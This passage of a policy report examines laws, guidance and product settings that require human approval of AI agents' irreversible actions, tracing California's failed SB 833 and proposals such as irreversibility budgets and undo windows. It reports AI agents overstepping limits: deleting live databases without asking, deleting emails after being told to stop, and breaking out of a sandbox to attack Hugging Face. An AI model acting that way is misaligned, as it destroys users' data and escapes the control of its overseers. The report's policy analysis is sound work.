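Postponing the high-risk duties gives regulators time to learn, but it also lets more products reach the market before the duties apply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems on sale before 2 August 2026 generally had to comply only if their design later changed significantly. Agent makers change their products often, so few agents would keep such an exemption for long.

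The European Commission has since proposed a rule about a specific action, outside the AI Act. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a consumer protection proposal of 11 November, would apply to software that makes contracts for consumers. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would choose whether to confirm each contract, but would always have to confirm one if the agent's provider had a conflict of interest. The Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

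## Why has the United States passed no such limit?

As of December 2026, no federal or state statute in the United States requires a person to approve irreversible actions by AI agents in general. The closest laws each cover one field, such as denials of medical care or dismissals of employees. California's AB 316 is broader, but it only removes one legal defence after someone has suffered harm. Another California bill, SB 833, would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person approve an AI system's plans and actions in advance. Every committee and chamber that voted on the bill's content approved it unanimously, but it did not become law.

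### The history of SB 833

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced SB 833 in February 2025 as a single sentence saying that the Legislature intended to pass a law on the subject later. By late March, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 833* show, the bill would have required a state agency in charge of critical infrastructure, such as transport, energy or emergency services, to monitor its AI systems in real time and have a person approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. It exempted only existing systems that were critical to state infrastructure and that an immediate pause would destabilise.

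By late May the Senate's analysts had received no opposition. The Senate passed the bill on 3 June by 37 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833*. (The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, gives the vote as 36–0.)

In early July McNerney added a duty to report AI failures in critical infrastructure. The duty applied to "any entity" whose conduct could materially affect that infrastructure, so it covered private companies as well as state agencies. They would have had to report events such as a death, a serious disruption lasting more than an hour or a loss of more than $50,000. Deadlines ranged from four hours to 14 days, and the fine for failing to report was at most $500 a week.

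TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the reports could expose trade secrets and that companies would not know when the duty applied to them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). McNerney agreed to remove the reporting rules because of "concerns", including possible conflicts with other bills. The committee's analysts thought this resolved the opponents' main objection, and the committee approved the bill 15–0 on 16 July.

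The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. The committee puts expensive bills in a "suspense file" and decides on hundreds of them in one sitting. In August 2025 it made SB 833 a "two-year bill", which postponed the decision to the following year (Assembly Appropriations Committee, *Preliminary Results*, 2025). On 13 August 2026 it held the bill in committee, one of 293 on that day's list. This was the last chance for bills to leave the fiscal committees before the session ended, so those that did not advance were "effectively dead", according to the California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update*.

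The Assembly Appropriations Committee gave no specific reason for holding SB 833. Its *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists the bill as "Hold in committee", and the decision takes one short sentence in CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2026). The hearing opened with a general explanation that the committee often holds bills because they duplicate current law or because the state needs the money more elsewhere. The suspense file also lets lawmakers and interest groups kill bills "behind closed doors", according to KALW's *'Suspense files' on chopping block in Sacramento* (2026), so the public record may leave out the real reason.

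By then the bill seemed neglected. Nobody had amended it since July 2025, and it still required agencies to comply by 1 July 2026, six weeks before the hearing. McNerney had introduced another bill, SB 1011, in February 2026. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes it as a second try. SB 1011 applied to electricity and gas utilities and, as introduced, required human review and approval of automated decisions in certain circumstances (Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *SB 1011*, 2026). It passed three Senate committees, but on 28 May McNerney had it moved to the inactive file before the full Senate voted on it (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*).

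### What the exception would have left of the rule

The July 2025 amendments also replaced SB 833's narrow exception with a much wider one. An agency could skip advance approval if its oversight staff decided that it was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation, but the agency would then have to review the system's actions periodically. The privacy committee's analysts said this gave agencies necessary flexibility.

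Some systems did need it. California's transport department has tested traffic signals that use AI to adjust their timing to the traffic. Suppose such a system controls 100 junctions and adjusts each one every five minutes, making 1,200 changes an hour. If a person took 33 seconds to review each change, as estimated earlier, reviewing one hour's changes would take 11 hours.

But the bill did not define "substantially disruptive" or say how often periodic reviews had to happen. Employees of the agency that wanted to use the system would decide whether the exception applied, and nobody outside the agency had to agree. The agency would assess its own compliance once a year and send a summary to the state's Department of Technology. The bill set no penalty for breaking the approval rule.

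Almost any approval step slows down an automated system, so agencies could probably have exempted most of their systems from SB 833's approval requirement. They would still have had to monitor those systems in real time and have a trained employee in charge of oversight, because the new exception covered only approval. In practice, human approval would have been a default that an agency could turn off, much as users can turn off approval requests in Claude Code.

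The exception was also poorly suited to irreversible actions, because it depended on how much requiring approval would disrupt the system rather than on how much harm a mistake could cause. If an AI system wrongly opened a reservoir's gates, a periodic review would find the mistake only after the flood had happened. A better exception would have allowed periodic review only for actions the agency could reverse. The traffic signals would still have qualified, because the next signal change would replace a bad one.

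### Did SB 833 cost too much?

Cost is the explanation closest to what the committee said in its general remarks. Before the Senate vote, analysts estimated the Department of Technology's costs at about $933,000 a year. By August 2025, the department expected to need $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that. The Assembly's analysts thought the total for all agencies running such systems might reach tens of millions of dollars a year.

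That total was largely guesswork. Of the agencies that would have to supervise AI systems, only the Office of Emergency Services had estimated its costs, at $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards. The state's firefighting agency said that people already oversaw its AI tools, but it could not estimate the cost. The Legislature also lacked a reliable count of the systems involved. When the Department of Technology surveyed state bodies about "high-risk" automated decision systems, all 198 that responded reported having none. The privacy committee's analysts found this hard to reconcile with the agencies' widespread use of AI.

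Even $30 million would be about 0.01% of a state budget of more than $300 billion. But many other bills were competing for the same money, and after the July amendments this one no longer guaranteed that a person would approve any action. Cost is therefore a plausible but unproven reason for the committee's decision.

McNerney's choice to regulate only state agencies may have made this problem worse. It spared private companies the duty to supervise their systems but put the whole cost on the public budget. A rule for private companies would mostly cost the companies themselves, so government expense is a much weaker explanation for why Congress has not passed one.

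### Industry opposition

KALW's description of the suspense file suggests another explanation, that business groups stopped the bill in private. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, two other technology trade groups and the state's bankers had registered opposition to SB 833. Only two advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai, had registered support.

TechNet's objections to the privacy committee concerned incident reporting, which McNerney then removed from the bill. Those objections explain the removal, but not why the bill failed a year later. A comparison with three other California bills from 2026 also suggests that opposition alone doesn't explain the failure.

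| Bill | Main requirement | Support and opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 833 | State agencies approve AI actions on critical infrastructure, with a wide exception | Two advocacy groups in favour, five business groups against | Held on 13 August |
| SB 1011 | Utilities review and approve some automated decisions | Unions sponsored it | Inactive since 28 May |
| SB 1106 | A definition of agentic AI and related risk analysis | No registered opposition | Held on 13 August |
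| SB 947 | Employers have a person check certain disciplinary decisions | Unions sponsored it, California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition | Signed on 30 September |

SB 947 became law despite organised business opposition, while SB 1106 failed even though it faced none. Union support may have helped SB 947, but it was not enough for SB 1011. Four bills are too few to establish a general rule, and lobbyists may have said things in private that they did not put in writing.

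The votes on SB 1011 suggest that agreement is harder when a bill covers private companies. Its committee votes were 13–3, 7–2 and 5–2, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1011* (2026), and all the votes against it came from Republicans. Three of those Republicans, Brian Jones, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Kelly Seyarto, had voted for SB 833 in committee a year earlier. SB 1011 also included protections for utility workers, so the senators may have objected to those protections rather than to human approval.

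In national politics, the industry has more openly opposed strict rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new campaign group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. At the end of September 2026, AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Industry opposition therefore explains the lack of a federal law better than it explains the failure of SB 833. But Congress might not have restricted agents' actions even if companies had stayed silent, since they have mainly fought over rules for models and the states' power to regulate AI rather than a narrow rule about payments or deletions.

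### Disagreement over definitions

Legislators also disagree about what an AI agent is. California state senator Christopher Cabaldon tried to settle the definition with SB 1106. He argued that without clear distinctions, the Legislature could regulate some tools too heavily and others too lightly. The Senate passed the bill 39–0, but its definition ran into difficulty in the Assembly.

A system counted as agentic only if it could pursue a complex goal by breaking it into steps or delegating parts of it, carry out tasks or use outside tools, and reach beyond its own network or the user's. It also had to be "stochastic", meaning that its output depends partly on chance. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that the definition would exclude systems that can act and use outside services but cannot leave the network independently. One example would be an agent that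 can erase every record inside a hospital's closed network.

Analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed, and their *SB 1106* (2026) calls the definition "neither simple nor broad". They recommended defining such systems by what the systems do, because a definition based on today's technology could soon be out of date. Their analysis also described how Replit's agent deleted a live database in 2025, so legislators had an example of the harm by July 2026. The committee proposed replacing the definition with another from Cabaldon, but SB 1106 stopped in the Appropriations Committee on the same day as SB 833.

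This dispute cannot explain why SB 833 failed, because that bill did not need to define an agent. It used California's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which appears in 13 sections of state law. The California Chamber of Commerce also complained that SB 947 had "overly broad definitions", but Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill. Defining an agent is a serious problem only for a law that regulates agents as a category, which the stock market rule does not do.

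### Competition with China

President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz, among others, argue that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump made a version of this argument in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, where he described a race with adversaries and said that American companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome rules.

The argument has some force against rules that delay the development or release of new models, but much less against SB 833, which would have affected how California's own agencies used AI to run things like roads and dams. The committee analyses of the bill do not mention competition with China. TechNet's national security concern was that hackers or foreign governments might steal the incident reports from the state.

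A broad approval rule could slow down American firms that use agents, and China has no such general rule either. If a firm had to review every action it could not exactly undo, a competitor without that duty might have a real advantage. But checking five large payments a day would barely affect the firm's competitiveness, and would not affect how fast laboratories improve their models. Fear of China may explain why the Trump administration resists AI regulation in general, but it is a weak argument against a short list of restricted actions.

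### Federal pressure on the states

Executive Order 14365 was intended to discourage states from regulating AI. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which the department did in January 2026. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered burdensome, and states with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. Finally, the order called for a proposed federal statute to override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

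An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override a state law by statute, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The executive order is unlikely to have caused SB 833's first setback, because the Assembly committee postponed the bill in August 2025, more than three months before Trump signed the order. The order also said that the proposed federal statute should not override state laws on a state government's own use of AI, which was all that SB 833 regulated after McNerney removed the reporting rules.

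Federal pressure could still have influenced the final decision in August 2026. But later that month California's legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills, and Newsom signed many of them, including SB 947. According to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026), the bills covered subjects such as chatbots, digital replicas and workplace surveillance. The pressure did not stop California from regulating AI. It may have had more effect on states that cannot afford a long court case or depend more on the broadband money, and on bills that would bind private companies nationwide.

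The administration's policy affects federal law more directly. The administration seeks to limit state rules in the name of a national standard, but it has not proposed a national rule on which actions need a person's consent. Overriding state rules without such a national rule would leave fewer limits on agents.

### Reliance on existing law

The remark about duplication at the August 2026 hearing reflects a common argument that current law already does enough. California already required its Office of Emergency Services to analyse threats that generative AI could pose to critical infrastructure, but a risk analysis does not stop an AI system from acting. In its letter supporting SB 833, Oakland Privacy pointed out that human oversight was the bill's only main duty that did not directly echo an earlier executive order by the governor. The duplication argument therefore applied least to the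 bill's approval rule.

For private companies, the argument relies mainly on liability, which gives firms a reason to prevent harm but lets them choose how. Senators from both parties doubt that liability is enough for hacking, so Hawley and Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act.

The executive order that Trump issued in June 2026 also relies on enforcement after the event. It provides for prosecuting people who misuse agents and does not limit what an agent may do. If someone tells an agent to break into a company's network, prosecutors can charge that person much as they would someone who used any other hacking tool. This avoids having to decide which tool calls are irreversible, and it puts no burden on firms that use agents lawfully.

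But prosecuting misuse does little to prevent accidents such as the PocketOS deletion, which involved no criminal to deter. The government could adopt both the order, which could reduce deliberate attacks, and an approval rule or undo window, which is meant to address mistakes.

An executive order also has limited reach. A president can use one to tell federal prosecutors which cases to prioritise and agencies how to use their existing powers, but not to create a new crime or a general duty for private firms. To require every company to obtain consent before its AI agents made large payments, a president would need Congress to pass a law, or an existing statute that gave a regulator that power.

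### What the November 2026 elections may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January 2027 they will chair the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. This makes it harder for the administration to pass a law that overrides state rules and puts little in their place. Hearings on incidents involving agents also become more likely, and could give legislators a better record of which actions cause serious harm.

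A new federal limit would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so some Republicans would have to support it. That is possible, since Hawley is a Republican and the 37 senators who voted for SB 833 came from both parties. Any bill this Congress does not pass will lapse in January, so Hawley and Murphy would have to reintroduce theirs.

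In California, SB 833 lapsed when the legislative session ended, and a new two-year session begins on 7 December. McNerney's term runs until 2028, so the senator could introduce a new version, and Newsom's successor would decide whether to sign it. If the new version required approval only for actions an agency cannot reverse, agencies would have fewer decisions to review and less need for an exception. It would probably also cost less than the bill the Appropriations Committee held.

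## What do official guidelines and company rules ask for?

Official guidelines recommend that a person approve an agent's irreversible actions, though no general law requires it. OpenAI researchers made an early version of this proposal in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). They argued that some decisions, such as making a large, irreversible financial transaction, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. By 2026 several governments were giving similar advice. All of this guidance is voluntary, so a firm that ignores it faces no penalty unless a contract, an insurer or a court gives it some force.

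### Singapore's list of irreversible actions

Singapore launched its guidance in Davos on 22 January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies that use agents. The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies.

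The framework advises organisations to "define significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". It suggests four kinds. The first is high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare. The second is irreversible actions, such as "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments". The third is unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the task. The fourth is any action the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a chosen sum.

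These examples are concrete enough for a programmer to use, but broad. Waghmare and Sufi would class a refundable payment as compensable, and a customer service firm that followed the list literally would have to approve every email. The framework lets firms narrow the list and sets no minimum sum or number of recipients.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a software company, scored its internal IT requests on how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer's approval. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it before it runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

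Dayos treats everything in the first group as fully reversible and audits a sample biweekly. But that group includes requests for access, and revoking access days later does not recover what someone has already copied. Firms that classify their own actions can easily label an irreversible action as reversible.

A person can also consent to a batch of actions in advance. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one considered decision a month instead of approving every salary, but a wrong payment within the limits could still go through.

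Under the framework, approval requests should also be short and make the risk clear, and firms should audit their reviewers by tracking how often reviewers refuse or change an action and how long they take. A low refusal rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is reliable. If one request in 1,000 is bad, even a perfect reviewer would need to see about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of refusing at least one. Response times can reveal a problem sooner, since an average of 1.2 seconds, which ProPublica reported at Cigna, would be suspicious on the first day.

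The framework suggests refusing an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. This makes sense for a payment, but it would leave the greenhouse unheated on a freezing night.

The framework recommends controls in the surrounding software over written instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". IMDA applied this advice to OpenClaw, the assistant that kept deleting Summer Yue's emails after she told it to stop. IMDA recommends, among other things, enforcing approval requirements through the system where possible, testing the restrictions by attempting forbidden actions, and not leaving the agent unsupervised for long.

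### Advice from the allied cybersecurity agencies

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and cybersecurity agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its wording is firmer than Singapore's: "Prevent agents from autonomously executing high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval".

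The agencies recommend approval where an error would do serious damage, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress means sending data out of an organisation's network. Payments aren't on the list, although in one of the guidance's scenarios an attacker uses a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies also advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

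The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has approved it, because logs may be the only evidence of what else an agent or an attacker did. In another scenario, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs.

Under the guidance, the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide when it needs approval. Products such as Magentic-UI and the automated review mode of Claude Code may conflict with this, because a second model decides which actions need human approval. Their makers could reply that people designed the reviewer and chose its rules, but if the reviewer counts as part of the agentic system, the system is still deciding when to ask.

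Besides recommending approval, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals much the same advice. Many companies already use agents for tasks outside these limits. The advice on access is easier to follow than the advice on tasks and may prevent more harm. The agencies recommend replacing long-lived passwords and tokens with ones that expire when a job ends. A token of that kind, limited to its original job, would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion without requiring anyone's approval.

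### NIST's work on standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: that people adopt agents with confidence, that agents act securely for their users, and that they work smoothly with other systems. The programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, puts industry-led standards first and adds the goal of US technological dominance. Neither the aims nor the planned standards set a rule about which actions need consent.

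Some of the work could still make such a rule easier to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury describes a NIST concept paper on identifying agents and authorising what they do, and meetings to hear from the finance, health care and education sectors. If agents had to identify themselves and show what their users had authorised, a bank could ask for confirmation only when an agent exceeded its authority. The authorisation would have to be specific, since a credential that permits "payments" would also cover paying a forged invoice.

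### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

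Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises the Accord's four parts. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. Its text leaves open whether these steps could later become law.

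The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

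In one commitment about what agents do, the companies promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The December statement repeats the promise in slightly different words, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It followed several incidents during testing, including the break-in at Hugging Face and four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

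The wording might also cover the PocketOS case, since the agent used a token that the company had meant for something else. It would not cover the agent that deleted a developer's stock-options files, because the developer had given it access to the machine. It also would not cover an assistant that pays a forged invoice through the proper banking tool. None of the Accord's four commitments requires asking for approval, keeping backups or offering an undo window. They also apply only to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, which leaves out most of the firms that connect agents to databases and bank accounts.

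### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave and is used in training. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions. It reasons that mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone, so the moment before such an action is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Because waiting can take a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic also encourages Claude to keep working in ways that people can easily reverse.

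OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its September 2025 version limited agents to an agreed scope of autonomy, which had to define which side effects were acceptable and when the agent had to pause for clarification or approval. OpenAI has since revised the document.

In both cases the model itself decides whether a call is serious enough to ask about, a decision the cybersecurity agencies want people to make. The model may also judge badly. Three months after Anthropic published that version of the constitution, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database without asking. Such rules are still useful as a second line of defence, especially against actions nobody listed.

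### Approval settings in products

Default settings are more precise, because the software has to stop at a definite point. Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, one of Singapore's case studies, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or make network requests. It also explains in plain language what a complicated shell command will do, which helps with the problem Zhong and colleagues found in approval requests that show only the command.

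In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. This seems backwards, since a shell command can usually do more damage than an edit. To reduce the risk, CodeBuddy asks for approval again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

OpenAI's products have used different boundaries. The company trained ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. Users had to watch while it did certain tasks, such as sending email. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had a default mode in 2025 that let it work freely inside the project's folder but required approval to go outside the folder or use the network. That boundary protects other people's systems better than it protects the project, because the agent could still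 overwrite the project's files.

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default on individual and team plans was to ask the user before every action. Anthropic then switched the default to an automated reviewer. No law required Anthropic to show an authority that the new default was safer.

### Can anyone check?

Outsiders, including customers comparing agents, often have little information about a product's safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. These figures measure disclosure rather than safety, since a developer may run tests without publishing them.

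The table compares the main documents and settings on three points.

| Guidance or rule | Does it name the actions? | Does it require approval? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Yes, including deletions, messages and payments | Recommends it | The organisation itself |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Yes, including system resets and deletion of critical records | Recommends it, in firm terms | The organisation itself |
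| NIST's agent programme | No | No | There is no rule to check |
| White House Accord | Only hacking and unintended access | No | An auditor the company hires |
| Developers' rules for models | In general terms | Leaves it to the model's judgment | Outsiders can test behaviour but not inspect training |
| Product defaults | Usually by type of tool | Often, until the user or the maker changes the setting | Any user |

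The two documents that most clearly name actions rely on organisations to check themselves. The Accord provides for an outside auditor but gives the auditor no list of actions to check against. Each company sets its own minimum standards, and the auditor's findings go to the company's board. An auditor could fairly easily test something like Singapore's list by giving an agent tasks that call for a deletion or payment and recording whether it waits for approval. Compliance with the constitution would be harder to test, because reasonable people may disagree about whether a pause was worth the delay.

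The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more closely tied to enforcement, but it doesn't require approval of particular actions either. The safety hints in the Model Context Protocol could help an auditor find the tools to test, if the tools' developers filled them in honestly.

### How guidance can acquire legal force

The simplest route is a contract. IMDA advises organisations to settle with their suppliers who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. A customer could add a clause forbidding the agent to delete data or make payments without a named employee's consent. If the agent acted without that consent, the supplier would have broken the contract, but a liability cap might limit what the customer could recover. Small customers who must accept standard terms are unlikely to get such a clause.

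Governments can also make guidance binding when they buy software. A set of NIST security controls began as guidance, but US defence contractors must follow it because their contracts require it. In 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in its contracts with the Army and Air Force. According to the settlement, the company had reported a score of 104 out of 110, and an outside consultant later put it at minus 142. A defence ministry could make human approval of certain agent actions a condition of purchase, and would have similar means of enforcing it.

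Insurers can make a precaution a condition of cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had wrongly stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could likewise ask whether a firm's agents can delete a live database without approval, and a firm that answered falsely could lose its cover. If insurers did ask, firms would have a reason to check their settings before an accident.

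Guidance can also influence what a court regards as reasonable care. In the classic US case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If a company's agent deleted a car rental firm's bookings, the firm could make a similar argument. It could cite the joint cybersecurity guidance as evidence that requiring approval before deleting critical records was a known precaution, even if few companies took it.

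The guidance would not settle the case, and the agencies that wrote it disclaim liability for losses from relying on it. A court could still consider their advice.

A statute can give guidance more definite legal effect. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. The law covers certain harmful uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination, but not accidental deletions. A legislature could offer the same kind of defence to firms that follow a recognised list of actions that need approval. This would reward firms for adopting the list without making it compulsory.

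## What binding limits have been proposed, and how would they work?

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed six main kinds of binding limit on AI agents. Three directly concern irreversible actions: mandatory approval for a list of named actions, a budget for irreversible effects, and compulsory undo windows. The other three would limit the authority people give agents, let a government shut systems down, or ban fully autonomous agents. These could prevent some irreversible actions, but they would apply whether or not an agent's actions were reversible.

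### Mandatory approval for named actions

A statute of this kind might require a company to have a named employee give approval each time an agent tries to delete a live database or send more than €10,000 to a new payee. The software would have to hold the action, show the employee what it would do, and record the employee's decision. California's SB 833 came closest to this, but it covered any plan or action by certain state systems rather than a short list of actions.

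Hacker and Holweg's proposal to reserve some legal acts for people would work through contract law. If courts refused to enforce contracts that broke this rule, sellers would have a reason to check that a person had agreed to the contract, so the rule would need little policing. But this would not work for deleting a database, because declaring the deletion void does not restore the data.

Lawmakers would have to choose whether to put the duty on the deployer or on the service that carries out the action. A deployer's approval step fails if the agent finds another route to the service. A bank or hosting company receives the instruction whichever route the agent uses, but it usually can't tell agents from people, so it would have to ask all its customers for confirmation. Enforcement would be easier against banks, which financial regulators already inspect, than against most firms that use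 agents.

Valente supports a short list, and Singapore's government and the allied cybersecurity agencies recommend requiring approval for many of the same actions, although only as guidance. Anthropic objects to a much broader rule. A short list would fail if the employee clicked "yes" without checking, or if the agent did something nobody had listed. It could also fail if the agent split a payment, since five payments of €9,900 would move nearly €50,000 without any request for approval.

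### An irreversibility budget

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a limit on the running total. It is meant for military agents, whose individually minor actions can add up to something nobody can reverse. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The score depends on whether anyone can undo the change, how much it affects, and how quickly someone would have to act to reverse it. The software adds up the scores:

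total after *t* actions = score of action 1 + score of action 2 + … + score of action *t*

When the total reaches the budget, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. The military commander sets the budget for each mission and decides whether to replenish it. The developer builds the scoring into the agent, the agency that buys the agent checks the scores, and a national regulator sets minimum standards for assigning them. In an ordinary company, the deployer would take the commander's place, but there might be nobody to check the scores.

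The table uses invented scores to show how a budget of 2.0 would apply to a day's work by the bookkeeper's assistant. The assistant sends 20 emails, then pays three invoices, then deletes an old folder that has no copy. Each time it asks to continue, a person agrees and the count restarts from zero.

| Who sets the scores | Each email | Each payment | The deletion | Day's total | Requests to continue |
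|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that wants few interruptions | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A cautious regulator | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2 |
| A regulator that treats every email as irreversible | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 22.2 | 11 |

With the firm's scores, the assistant can finish without asking anyone. Waghmare and Sufi's classification treats an email as fully irreversible, and with that score the assistant has to stop after every second message. Dividing every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying the budget by ten, so a regulator that fixed the budget but let firms choose the scores would achieve very little.

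In the regulators' rows, the assistant makes its last request only after it has deleted the folder. Sahoo's formula counts an action only after the agent has taken it, so an agent with any budget left can take one more action of any size. Sahoo also wants agents to show their operators the planned actions and the projected total, which would reveal the deletion in advance if the operator looked. A legislature could address this more reliably by requiring each proposed action to be counted before it runs. Even then, a budget of 2.0 would allow one action with a score of 1, so budgets are better at limiting many small effects than at preventing a single disaster.

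In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5.0, but the practical limit is lower. The software tracks six measures of human control, including the share of the budget that remains, and the lowest determines how freely a drone may act. If that measure is below 0.6, the drone may take only reversible actions. A drone that has used more than 2.0 of its budget has less than 60% left, so it is already restricted to reversible actions.

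Many agents can together use far more than any one agent's budget, so Sahoo also sets a collective limit. The eight drones have individual budgets totaling 40.0, but they all have to stop when their combined use reaches 25.0. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. With a budget of 5.0 each and no collective limit, they could have used about 3,500 in total. A collective limit works only if the agents can't tamper with the counter, and the agents in that attack had already broken out of a restricted environment.

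Sahoo warns that an enemy could disable the drones by triggering the restrictions, for example with false sensor data. A fraudster could similarly provoke so many requests to continue that a firm's staff stopped reading them. The drone mission is hypothetical, and Sahoo acknowledges that the scores would need calibration against real agents. The budget is still a research proposal, and none of the US bills described below includes one.

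### Compulsory undo windows and saved copies

A law could require services such as hosting companies, banks and mail providers to delay certain actions, or to keep a copy for a fixed period, no matter who gave the instruction. Railway, a hosting company, already voluntarily keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. A statute could require the same of every hosting company above a certain size.

Similar rules exist for other purposes. EU consumers who buy goods online generally have 14 days to withdraw and get their money back, and the reason for that right applies whether a person or an AI agent places the order. Exceptions cover purchases that are hard to resell, such as custom-made goods and hotel rooms for particular dates. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed, but not required, to hold a payment for up to four business days if they suspect fraud.

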